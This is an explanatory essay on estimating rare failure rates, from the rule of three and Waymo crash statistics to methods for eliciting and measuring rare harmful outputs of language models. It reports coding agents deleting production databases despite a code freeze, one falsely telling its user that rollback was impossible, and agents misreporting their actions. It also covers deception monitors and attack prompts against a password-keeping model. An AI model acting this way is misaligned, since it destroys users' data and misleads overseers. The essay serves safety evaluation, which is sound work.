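This is the rule of three. If the firm's agent makes 20 database changes without an error, the rule gives an upper bound of 15% on its error rate (the exact equation gives 13.9%). The record is therefore compatible with an agent that makes no errors and with one that gets one change in eight wrong.

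The 95% means that someone who states this bound after every clean record, and claims nothing otherwise, will state a bound that is too low in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean that this particular agent's error rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what else the firm knows about the agent. The trials must also be independent. Twenty runs of the same routine migration give little evidence about other kinds of database change.

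*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, before and after further training on secure code. The model had to write software that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand runs of each version typically produced no failure, so by the rule of three both failure rates were probably below 0.15%. It took a few hundred thousand runs to tell whether the training had made failures rarer.

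Reichherzer and colleagues write that "Zero is not a rate". They cite a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs, which is still consistent with an error rate as high as about one in 930. They also quote a figure of 0.0% from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Readers need to know how many samples such a figure came from to calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

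### When some failures occur

After one or more failures, the firm needs an interval with two ends. The lower end is the rate at which so many failures, or more, would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the rate at which so few, or fewer, would have a 2.5% chance. For rare failures in many trials, the Poisson distribution gives these limits:

| Failures seen | 95% interval for the expected number |
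|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing these limits by the number of trials turns them into rates. The upper limit for zero failures is 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at the upper end. With few trials, the binomial version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is more accurate. For one error in 20 database changes, it runs from 0.1% to 25%.

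The Wilson interval is a common approximation that also works for small counts. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported accidents involving AI agents and ran current models on them. It uses the Wilson interval to put an upper bound on the rate of harm of about 20% after 15 harmless sessions and 11% after 30. The formula in many textbooks, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from 0% to 0% after zero failures, because the estimated standard error is then zero.

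Comparing two systems takes many more trials than bounding one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 95% level, each system needs about

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a vendor claims that a new agent halves the error rate on database changes from 5% to 2.5%. Checking the claim would take about 900 changes per agent, and the firm makes that many in 45 months. When p₁ is small and p₂ is half of it, the formula gives about 47/p₁ trials per system, nearly 16 times as many as the rule of three. If p₁ is one in 10,000, each system needs about 470,000 trials.

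Large differences can be detected in few runs. Wang and colleagues run each accident with and without the hazard blamed for it and compare the two counts with Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Four harmful sessions out of 15 with the hazard, against none out of 15 without it, would just pass that test at the 5% level, before their correction for running many tests.

### Testing the rare class on purpose

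A random sample of the firm's actions would contain very few database changes. Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing in advance how many cases to test from each action class. Suppose the firm tests 400 database changes on a copy of its database and finds 20 errors, then tests 1,000 ordinary edits and finds five. The conditional error rate is 5% for database changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, and 0.5% for ordinary edits.

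The tests produced 25 errors in 1,400, or 1.8%. This greatly overestimates the error rate in the firm's actual work, because database changes made up 29% of the tests but are a much smaller share of that work. Weighting each class by its base rate gives an overall error rate of 0.51%, which the firm should report alongside the separate rates for the two classes.

How to divide the tests depends on what the firm wants to know. A rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 makes the number of tests in each class proportional to b√(e(1 − e)), where b is the base rate and e a rough guess at the error rate. To estimate the aggregate error rate, the firm would spend only 0.6% of its tests on database changes. To estimate the expected cost of errors, it multiplies each class's share by severity, and database changes then get about 76% of the tests. (This assumes that every test costs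 the same, while a staged database change probably costs more.)

Testing each kind of case separately also shows where a system fails. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assessed Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's test track. The system had six of the 14 driving competencies tested, and its estimated crash rate was about three per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human average. That rate is enough to keep the system off the road, but a developer learns more from the list of the eight competencies it lacks.

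### When the test cases differ from those in use

Weighting by base rates corrects the mix of classes but not differences between test cases and real cases within a class. Suppose the firm's agent errs on 1% of staged database changes, but the staged copy leaves out the test database that the live site also uses. If one in ten real changes involves that database and the agent gets half of those wrong, its real error rate is 5.9%. More tests on the same copy would narrow the confidence interval around 1% without bringing the estimate closer to the real rate.

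The Replit accident shows how large this effect can be. In a rebuilt version where the tests shared the production database, current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions, according to Wang and colleagues. In an otherwise identical version with a temporary database, the models left the records intact in all 15 sessions. An evaluator who tested only the second version would have reported no failures.

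The best protection is to draw test cases from logs of real requests, including the state of the systems at the time. Once someone identifies a hazard, the firm can also use the logs to estimate how often it occurs.

### When the grader makes mistakes

This section has so far assumed that failures are counted correctly. In large tests, another model or a monitoring program often does the counting, and its mistakes can outnumber the failures. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 cases, and a grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of the correct cases. In a million cases, it flags 100 failures and 9,999 correct cases, so 99% of its flags are false. Using the flag rate as the error rate would give 1.01%, which is about 100 times too high.

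The standard correction comes from medical screening. In *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) gave the formula

true rate = (flag rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

where f is the share of correct cases that the grader flags and m is its miss rate. In the example, (1.0099% − 1%) / 0.99 gives back 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

The correction fails when f is much larger than the true rate, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If f were 1% but the evaluator believed it to be 0.99%, the corrected rate would double, and a belief of 1.02% would make it negative. Estimating f to within 0.005 percentage points, half the true rate, would take about 15 million cases known to be correct.

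This makes published flag rates hard to interpret. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. A rate of deception can't be inferred from that number alone, because a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.17% would flag as many responses from a model that never deceived anyone.

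People can remove most false alarms by checking the flags by hand, which requires looking at only about 1% of the cases, but the failures that the grader missed remain uncounted. When a failure can be defined exactly, it is better to check for it with ordinary code. Wang and colleagues do this by inspecting the state of the system after each session, partly because agents misreport what they did. The firm could use a script to compare the customer records before and after a change. The script would catch a wiped table every time, but it couldn't judge the result of an ambiguous request, such as the one to clear out old customers.

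### Driving

Driving has the longest public record of this kind of counting. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

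That mileage would only show that the cars were no worse than people. Estimating their death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x. Kalra and Paddock found that, at the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer would take 5 billion miles by RAND's method, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Even that is too few for a reliable test, because it places the expected result exactly at the threshold of significance. The test would succeed only about half the time, and an 80% chance of success would take more than twice as many miles.

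*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such estimates rest on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is fair for real data with up to about ten fatal crashes. It doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact equation, and it matters little at 96 deaths.

When RAND published its report, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, close to RAND's figure. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

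| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are based on the Poisson limits for Waymo's count, with the human rate treated as known. This is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all of the statistical uncertainty comes from Waymo's smaller fleet.

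The human crash rates come from police reports on passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes are missing from police reports, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Errors in the adjustment could move the result outside the narrow interval for injuries, but they are far too small to explain the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo does not adjust the rate for serious injuries this way.

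An independent check found a smaller but still large reduction. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a person would normally have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The Poisson interval for 64 crashes puts the reduction between 59% and 75%, without accounting for uncertainty about which crashes people would report. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%.

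Only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for other companies. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports crashes to the federal regulator. But the share of a company's crashes that happen at intersections could fall even if its cars crashed more often than before.

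#### The same 100% in three cities

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The three records differ in how strongly they support a low crash rate, because they cover different numbers of miles. Under the rule of three, when no crashes have been observed, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about three divided by the miles driven.

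| City | Miles, millions | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo crashes | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a clean record about 15% of the time. Austin is borderline because the two-sided limit of 3.7 crashes would put its upper bound slightly above the human rate.

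Splitting the data by crash type raises the same difficulty, but it shows differences that the total does not show. Waymo's injury crash rate was 96% below the human rate for collisions between vehicles at intersections and 48% below it for front-to-rear collisions. Waymo had nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 13. The interval for a count of nine is about four to 17, which includes 13, so this difference could be chance.

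#### What the mileage has not settled

Critics object to comparing Waymo with the average human fleet, which includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the result mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance claims help address the objection about old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But drivers of the newest vehicles can also be drunk or distracted, so the claims don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate that driver's crash rate.

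Waymo acknowledges that deaths are still too rare to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had a death rate 20 times lower, they would most likely have caused no deaths so far, and that record would only just show that they were no worse than human drivers. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles in its latest quarter. At that pace, reaching 5 billion miles would take more than 20 years, though a growing fleet would reach that total sooner.

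The serious-injury result makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, since that category includes fatal crashes and contains only three crashes in all. It is weaker evidence about conditions that the data leave out, such as freeways and snow. The total also combines many versions of Waymo's software. Counting only the latest version would be more useful, but it would leave fewer miles to estimate from. If an update introduced a rare and deadly fault, the miles driven on older versions would mask it in the total for some time.

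### The limits of testing life-critical software

Engineers of aircraft software met this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered failure rates on the order of one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test machine. A thousand machines would still need more than 300 years. Butler and Finelli argued that having several independently written programs vote doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation then assumes that the programs seldom fail together, and demonstrating that takes as much testing as before.

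Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior (a distribution of belief held before the test) and updates it on the results. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

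t / (t + s)

A program that has run without failing for some period, such as a year, has an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. An engineer who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a few thousand hours of testing must have been very confident before the test began.

The even prior may be too pessimistic, because engineers usually know something about how a system was built. But they can seldom justify a complete prior distribution, and they could choose one that gives the answer they want. In conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some low value ε, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to self-driving cars.

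Suppose the engineer wants to show that the failure rate is no higher than b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n trials without a failure, the probability that the rate is at or below b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Here b is the human death rate in RAND's calculation, and ε is a tenth of it. An engineer who is 90% sure beforehand that the car's death rate is at most ε needs about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that the car is no worse than human drivers. An engineer who is only 50% sure beforehand needs about 300 million, slightly more than RAND's figure.

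The saving comes entirely from the 90%, which must be based on evidence other than the test miles, such as proofs about parts of the design. Even this method hardly helps for rates far below what anyone can test. With a target of one failure in a billion hours and 10,000 clean hours of testing, the two likelihoods in the formula are almost equal, so the probability barely moves from θ.

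## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Counting works well enough for the firm's 5% error rate on database changes. It works badly for a much rarer accident, such as the agent wiping every customer record, which might happen in one change out of 10,000. If a failure has probability p, then n independent runs produce about np failures, and the count typically varies by about √(np). The standard error, as a fraction of p, is r = 1/√(np), so an evaluator needs about

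n ≈ 1/(p r²)

runs. For p = 1 in 10,000 and r = 0.3, that is some 110,000 runs, and the 95% interval would still reach about 60% above and below the estimate.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) points out that language models now score close to 100% on many benchmarks, but that critical uses may call for 99.999% reliability ("five nines") instead of 99.9% ("three nines"). Measuring a failure rate of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 30% takes about 11,000 runs, and measuring a rate of 0.001% equally precisely takes about 1.1 million.

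An evaluator can use fewer runs by sampling more often where failures are common and correcting the estimate for that bias, or by measuring higher failure rates and extrapolating down to the rate of interest.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) at random, using probabilities it calculates. The same request can therefore produce a safe answer thousands of times before it produces a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 requests that the models should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

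Importance sampling estimates such rates with the help of a second model, the proposal, which fails more often. Each failing output x from the proposal counts by a weight,

w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the tested model produces x, and Q(x) is the probability that the proposal does. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of all samples, including those that didn't fail. Suppose 200 of 1,000 samples from the proposal are failures, with an average weight of 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.1, so the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A failure that is 2,000 times as common in the proposal as in the tested model counts as one two-thousandth of a failure, which makes the estimate correct on average.

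The number of samples depends on how often the proposal fails and how much the weights vary. A formula for the variance in Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, implies that an evaluator needs

n = (1 − s + c²) / (s r²)

samples, where s is the share of the proposal's samples that fail and c is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their mean. If s is 20% and all the weights are equal, 44 samples give a relative standard error of 0.3, compared with 110,000 by counting. With c = 2 the number rises to about 270, and with c = 10 to 5,600.

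Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it writes. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal states on unsafe and safe examples. Adding more of it produces more failures, but also outputs that the original model would almost never write, which makes the importance weights uneven. To limit this, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original model's, or switch back to the original model partway through an answer. They choose the settings in trial runs on some of the requests.

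Estimates from 1,000 steered samples per request mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and across the experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting. It could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But the direct counts are a weak check on the lowest rates. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples contain one failure on average, and the comparison leaves out requests whose direct count was zero. Some estimates for single requests were far lower, such as 5 in a trillion, and have not been confirmed by counting. Importance sampling also doesn't remove the grader's false alarms, so these can still outnumber the real failures.

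The failure rate for one request may also be a poor predictor of the rate for similar requests. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19%. Evaluators therefore have to sample different wordings of a request as well as different answers to it.

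### Kinds of failure that the proposal misses

The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing output that the tested model can. In a sample of practical size, that condition isn't enough. Suppose the firm's agent can wipe customer records in two ways, and a proposal makes only one of them common:

| Kind of failure | Rate in the agent | Rate in the proposal | Weight |
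|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the wrong table | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.00005 |
| Wipes the shared test database | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

The agent's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, the evaluator would see about 200 deletions of the wrong table and no wiped test database. The estimated rate would then be 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. In the other 1% of tests, the evaluator would see a wiped test database, and its weight of 9 would raise the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 90 times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but an evaluator usually runs only one.

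The problem would not be visible in the samples. All 200 observed failures have the same weight, so c appears to be zero and the estimate looks very precise. Yang and colleagues point out that effective sample size, a common diagnostic based on how even the observed weights are, can stay high while the sample misses an important kind of failure.

Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighting could underestimate or overestimate how often versions of Qwen3-8B write insecure functions. For one function, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, and the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low. None of the failing programs found by direct sampling appeared among the proposal's failures. For another function with no overlap, the estimate was 11 times too high. Where the proposal's failures included at least 90% of those found by direct sampling, reweighting was accurate to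 within about 40%. But an evaluator can calculate this overlap only after sampling directly, which takes many samples when failures are rare.

### Training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the failure, which are hard to get when the failure is very rare. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to serve as the proposal, in a procedure they call iterative unalignment. A yes-or-no test for failure can't guide this training at first because almost no outputs fail, so they use a stand-in score that rises as the model comes closer to failing.

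Their example is an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. The score could reward any delete command, with or without the permissions. This would waste some samples on harmless deletions, which the exact test for failure later discards. A score that left out some ways of failing would be worse, because the proposal would miss them. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and training strengthens the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven.

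Yang and colleagues checked the method on very rare artificial events whose probabilities they could calculate, such as a particular word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model computes the probability that the word comes next at each step, so every run contributes to a precise reference value even if the word never appears. They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and the rarest had probabilities of about 1 in a billion.

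For words with a chance of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million of appearing in a 50-token text from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples from a trained proposal distribution put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference value. Direct sampling needed about 92 million samples. Including the computation used to train the proposal, the method was about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling.

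The training that iterative unalignment requires makes it a poor choice for more common failures. When the event was three given words appearing in a fixed order, direct sampling was more efficient at a probability of 1 in 10,000, but iterative unalignment was 35 times as efficient at 1 in 800,000. It saved fewer samples when the words could appear in any order, because the proposal then had to cover more ways for the event to happen. Agent failures can usually happen in many ways too.

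### Making dangerous situations common

Some failures are rare because the situations that lead to them are rare. An evaluator can then apply importance sampling to the inputs, as Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains. The evaluator samples inputs likely to cause a failure more often than they occur in normal use, and weights each input by its probability in normal use divided by its probability in the test. If one in 1,000 real requests involves the shared test database, but half the requests in the firm's test do, each failure on such a request has a weight of 0.002.

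Engineers use the same idea to shorten driving tests, since almost nothing dangerous happens in most simulated miles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres when these could cause a crash, and to drive normally otherwise. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried the method on test tracks with a real car that responded to simulated traffic.

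Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously on one occasion in 10,000, and simulated drivers do so on one in ten. A crash after one dangerous cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash, and one after two counts as a millionth. The simulated traffic behaves normally at ordinary moments, so those moments keep a weight of 1, and a long drive doesn't by itself make the weights uneven.

But if real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator assumes, the estimated rate of crashes involving a single cut-in will be half the true rate. The test also leaves out dangers that the simulated vehicles can't create, such as a ladder lying in the road.

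### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

Developers often have versions of a model from before and after safety training. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used such a pair to estimate how often Qwen 3 4B shows rare harmful behaviours. They moved gradually from the model toward a less safe variant, whose failures are easier to count. Reichherzer and colleagues built on this approach in a method they call Amplify, Locate, Estimate.

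The first step amplifies the failure. If M is the model before safety training and N is the model after it, the log-probability of each possible next token u becomes

log p_α(u) = log p_M(u) + α [log p_M(u) − log p_N(u)] + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values reverse the effect of the safety training and go beyond it, so failures become more common than in either model.

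The second step finds a good value of α for the measurement. As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate climbs in roughly a straight line, then levels off as the rate approaches 100%. The best value is near the top of the straight part, where failures are common and the relationship is still roughly linear. The researchers measure how far the amplified model's token probabilities have moved from M's and infer the approximate shape of the failure curve from that distance, so they can find this value without checking outputs for failures.

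The third step estimates the failure rate from outputs at that single value of α. In the test on comparing secret tokens, α was 4.5, and 124 of 1,024 outputs were failures, or about 12%. Extrapolating from there requires the slope of the line. For each failing output, the token probabilities show how fast its log-probability changes with α, and the average of these rates of change over all failures is the slope of the log failure rate. The rate at any other value β is then

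rate at β = rate at α × exp[(β − α) × slope]

If the slope were 1.5, the 12% would correspond to a failure rate of about 1 in 7,000 for M and 1 in 32,000 for N. A slope of 1.7 would cut the estimate for N to a third of that, so a small error in the slope greatly changes an estimate extrapolated this far.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the count. Some counts contained as few as five failures, so part of the disagreement is probably chance.

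The method mainly reduces the number of outputs that have to be labelled, meaning checked for failures. For short pieces of code, it used about 14,000 labelled outputs, compared with 56,000 for an importance-sampling method adapted from Angell and colleagues. The two methods used similar numbers of outputs in total, about 50,000 and 56,000, and importance sampling was slightly more accurate. The reduction in labelling therefore matters most when checking an output takes a lot of work, such as when an engineer has to inspect a database after each run.

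Extrapolation did better than reweighting on functions where the amplified model missed some kinds of failure, but it also made large errors. One estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high. Both estimates can be computed from the same outputs, so Reichherzer and colleagues report the extrapolated one and use the reweighted one as a check. A large gap between the two is a reason to do more direct sampling.

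### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

A few unusual requests may account for most of a model's risk, and a small test may not include them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst request will be in a deployment much larger than the test. It gives each request an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities measure risk even when no answer in the test is a failure.

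They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p, and assume that the highest scores follow

ln(share of inputs that score above ψ) = aψ + b

This straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Many distributions have tails that approach one of three standard shapes, and the line fits the one called the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the highest score among n inputs, they set the share to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

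Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. On the fitted line, −ln p shrinks by a third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

Small risks can also add up over many requests. If a deployment receives 200,000 requests and each has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

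Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were off by at most one order, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

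Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text, because a model can calculate that in a single step. The true elicitation probability is higher, since the same information can appear in many wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, forecasts of when the highest elicitation probability would pass 50% were correct 75% of the time.

#### When the test lacks a rare kind of input

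The forecast assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast the highest probability, across toxic prompts from real users, that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Real prompts may be harder to forecast than the requests Jones and colleagues generated with a language model, because real users probably send more unusual kinds.

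In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from a program that searched for especially effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts would have an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain about three on average. If the test set contains none, the fitted line describes only the ordinary prompts. Better statistics can't fix this if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the attacks.

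Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest risks in the deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training can reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one trial without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any training signal that would raise an input's risk score.

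With this safeguard, training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and lowered the risk of a leak. In a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced the error by about as much. The training requires risk scores for as many inputs as the model would see in deployment, so it is mainly useful to a developer who will later need many forecasts from small tests.

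### Access to the model, and long agent runs

Each method needs something that direct counting doesn't, and all the tests so far have been on short tasks.

| Method | What it needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and examples of the failure | Single answers from models that don't reason at length |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a stand-in score | Texts of 10 to 50 tokens |
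| Amplify, Locate, Estimate (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | Short pieces of code |
| Gumbel-tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Test inputs that match real ones, and an elicitation probability for each | Single answers and multiple-choice questions |

Only Schwarzer and Niekum's trap-avoiding agent makes a sequence of decisions in these experiments, and its grid is far simpler than a company's software. None of the experiments includes a coding agent that works for hours with real tools.

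Long runs are especially hard for importance sampling because the weight of a run is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 50 tokens, c² in the formula for the number of samples would be about 0.13, which is harmless. Over 10,000 tokens, it would be about 70 billion. A proposal for a coding agent would probably have to change the agent's behaviour only at a few decisive points, such as the choice of a database command, just as the simulated drivers become dangerous only at certain moments. The evaluator wouldn't need to know the probability of each database response, because the database responds in the same way to both models and those probabilities cancel.

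If the firm rents its agent from a vendor, it probably can't see the model's weights or full token probabilities, so only the vendor could use the first three methods in the table. The firm could try the Gumbel-tail forecast by running each logged request many times on a copy of its database. A year of logs would contain about 240 database changes, so running each one 100 times would take 24,000 runs. But 100 runs will usually show no failures on a request whose failure probability is well below 1%, and the fit needs ten requests with measurable failure probabilities. The forecast would also leave out the most dangerous requests, those that touch the shared test database, if there were none that year.

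## How often coding agents take destructive actions

The invented firm's agent gets 5% of its database changes wrong. Real agents have also deleted production databases, and several research groups have tested how often agents make such mistakes. Their tests mostly show what an agent does once it meets a hazard. How often agents meet hazards in everyday work is much less certain.

### Two deleted databases

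In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database. Tom's Hardware reported that this wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

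The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back to an earlier state. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work and that he had recovered the data. The agent's development work put live data at risk because it used the same database as the live site. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and developing a mode in which the agent only makes plans.

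In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, the agent was working on the staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes before release. It used an access token with broad permissions at Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume. This erased the production database and its volume-level backups. Railway helped PocketOS recover data and patched its safeguards.

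In both cases, an agent working on development or staging software had access to live data, and nothing outside the agent stopped the deletion. Both companies recovered data, so the severity depended on the hosting arrangements as well as the agent's mistake. The PocketOS case also shows that a backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it too.

### Rebuilding reported accidents

An accident report can attribute an accident to a hazard, such as a shared database, without showing that the hazard caused it. Wang and colleagues tested such explanations by rebuilding 96 reported incidents in 108 offline versions. Most versions came in matched pairs, one with the hazard and one without it.

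In the rebuilt Replit accident, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search during a code freeze. According to the project's documentation, the tests and the live site share a database. Setting up the tests recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. A careful programmer would normally run the tests, and doing so is harmless in the matched version, where they use a temporary database.

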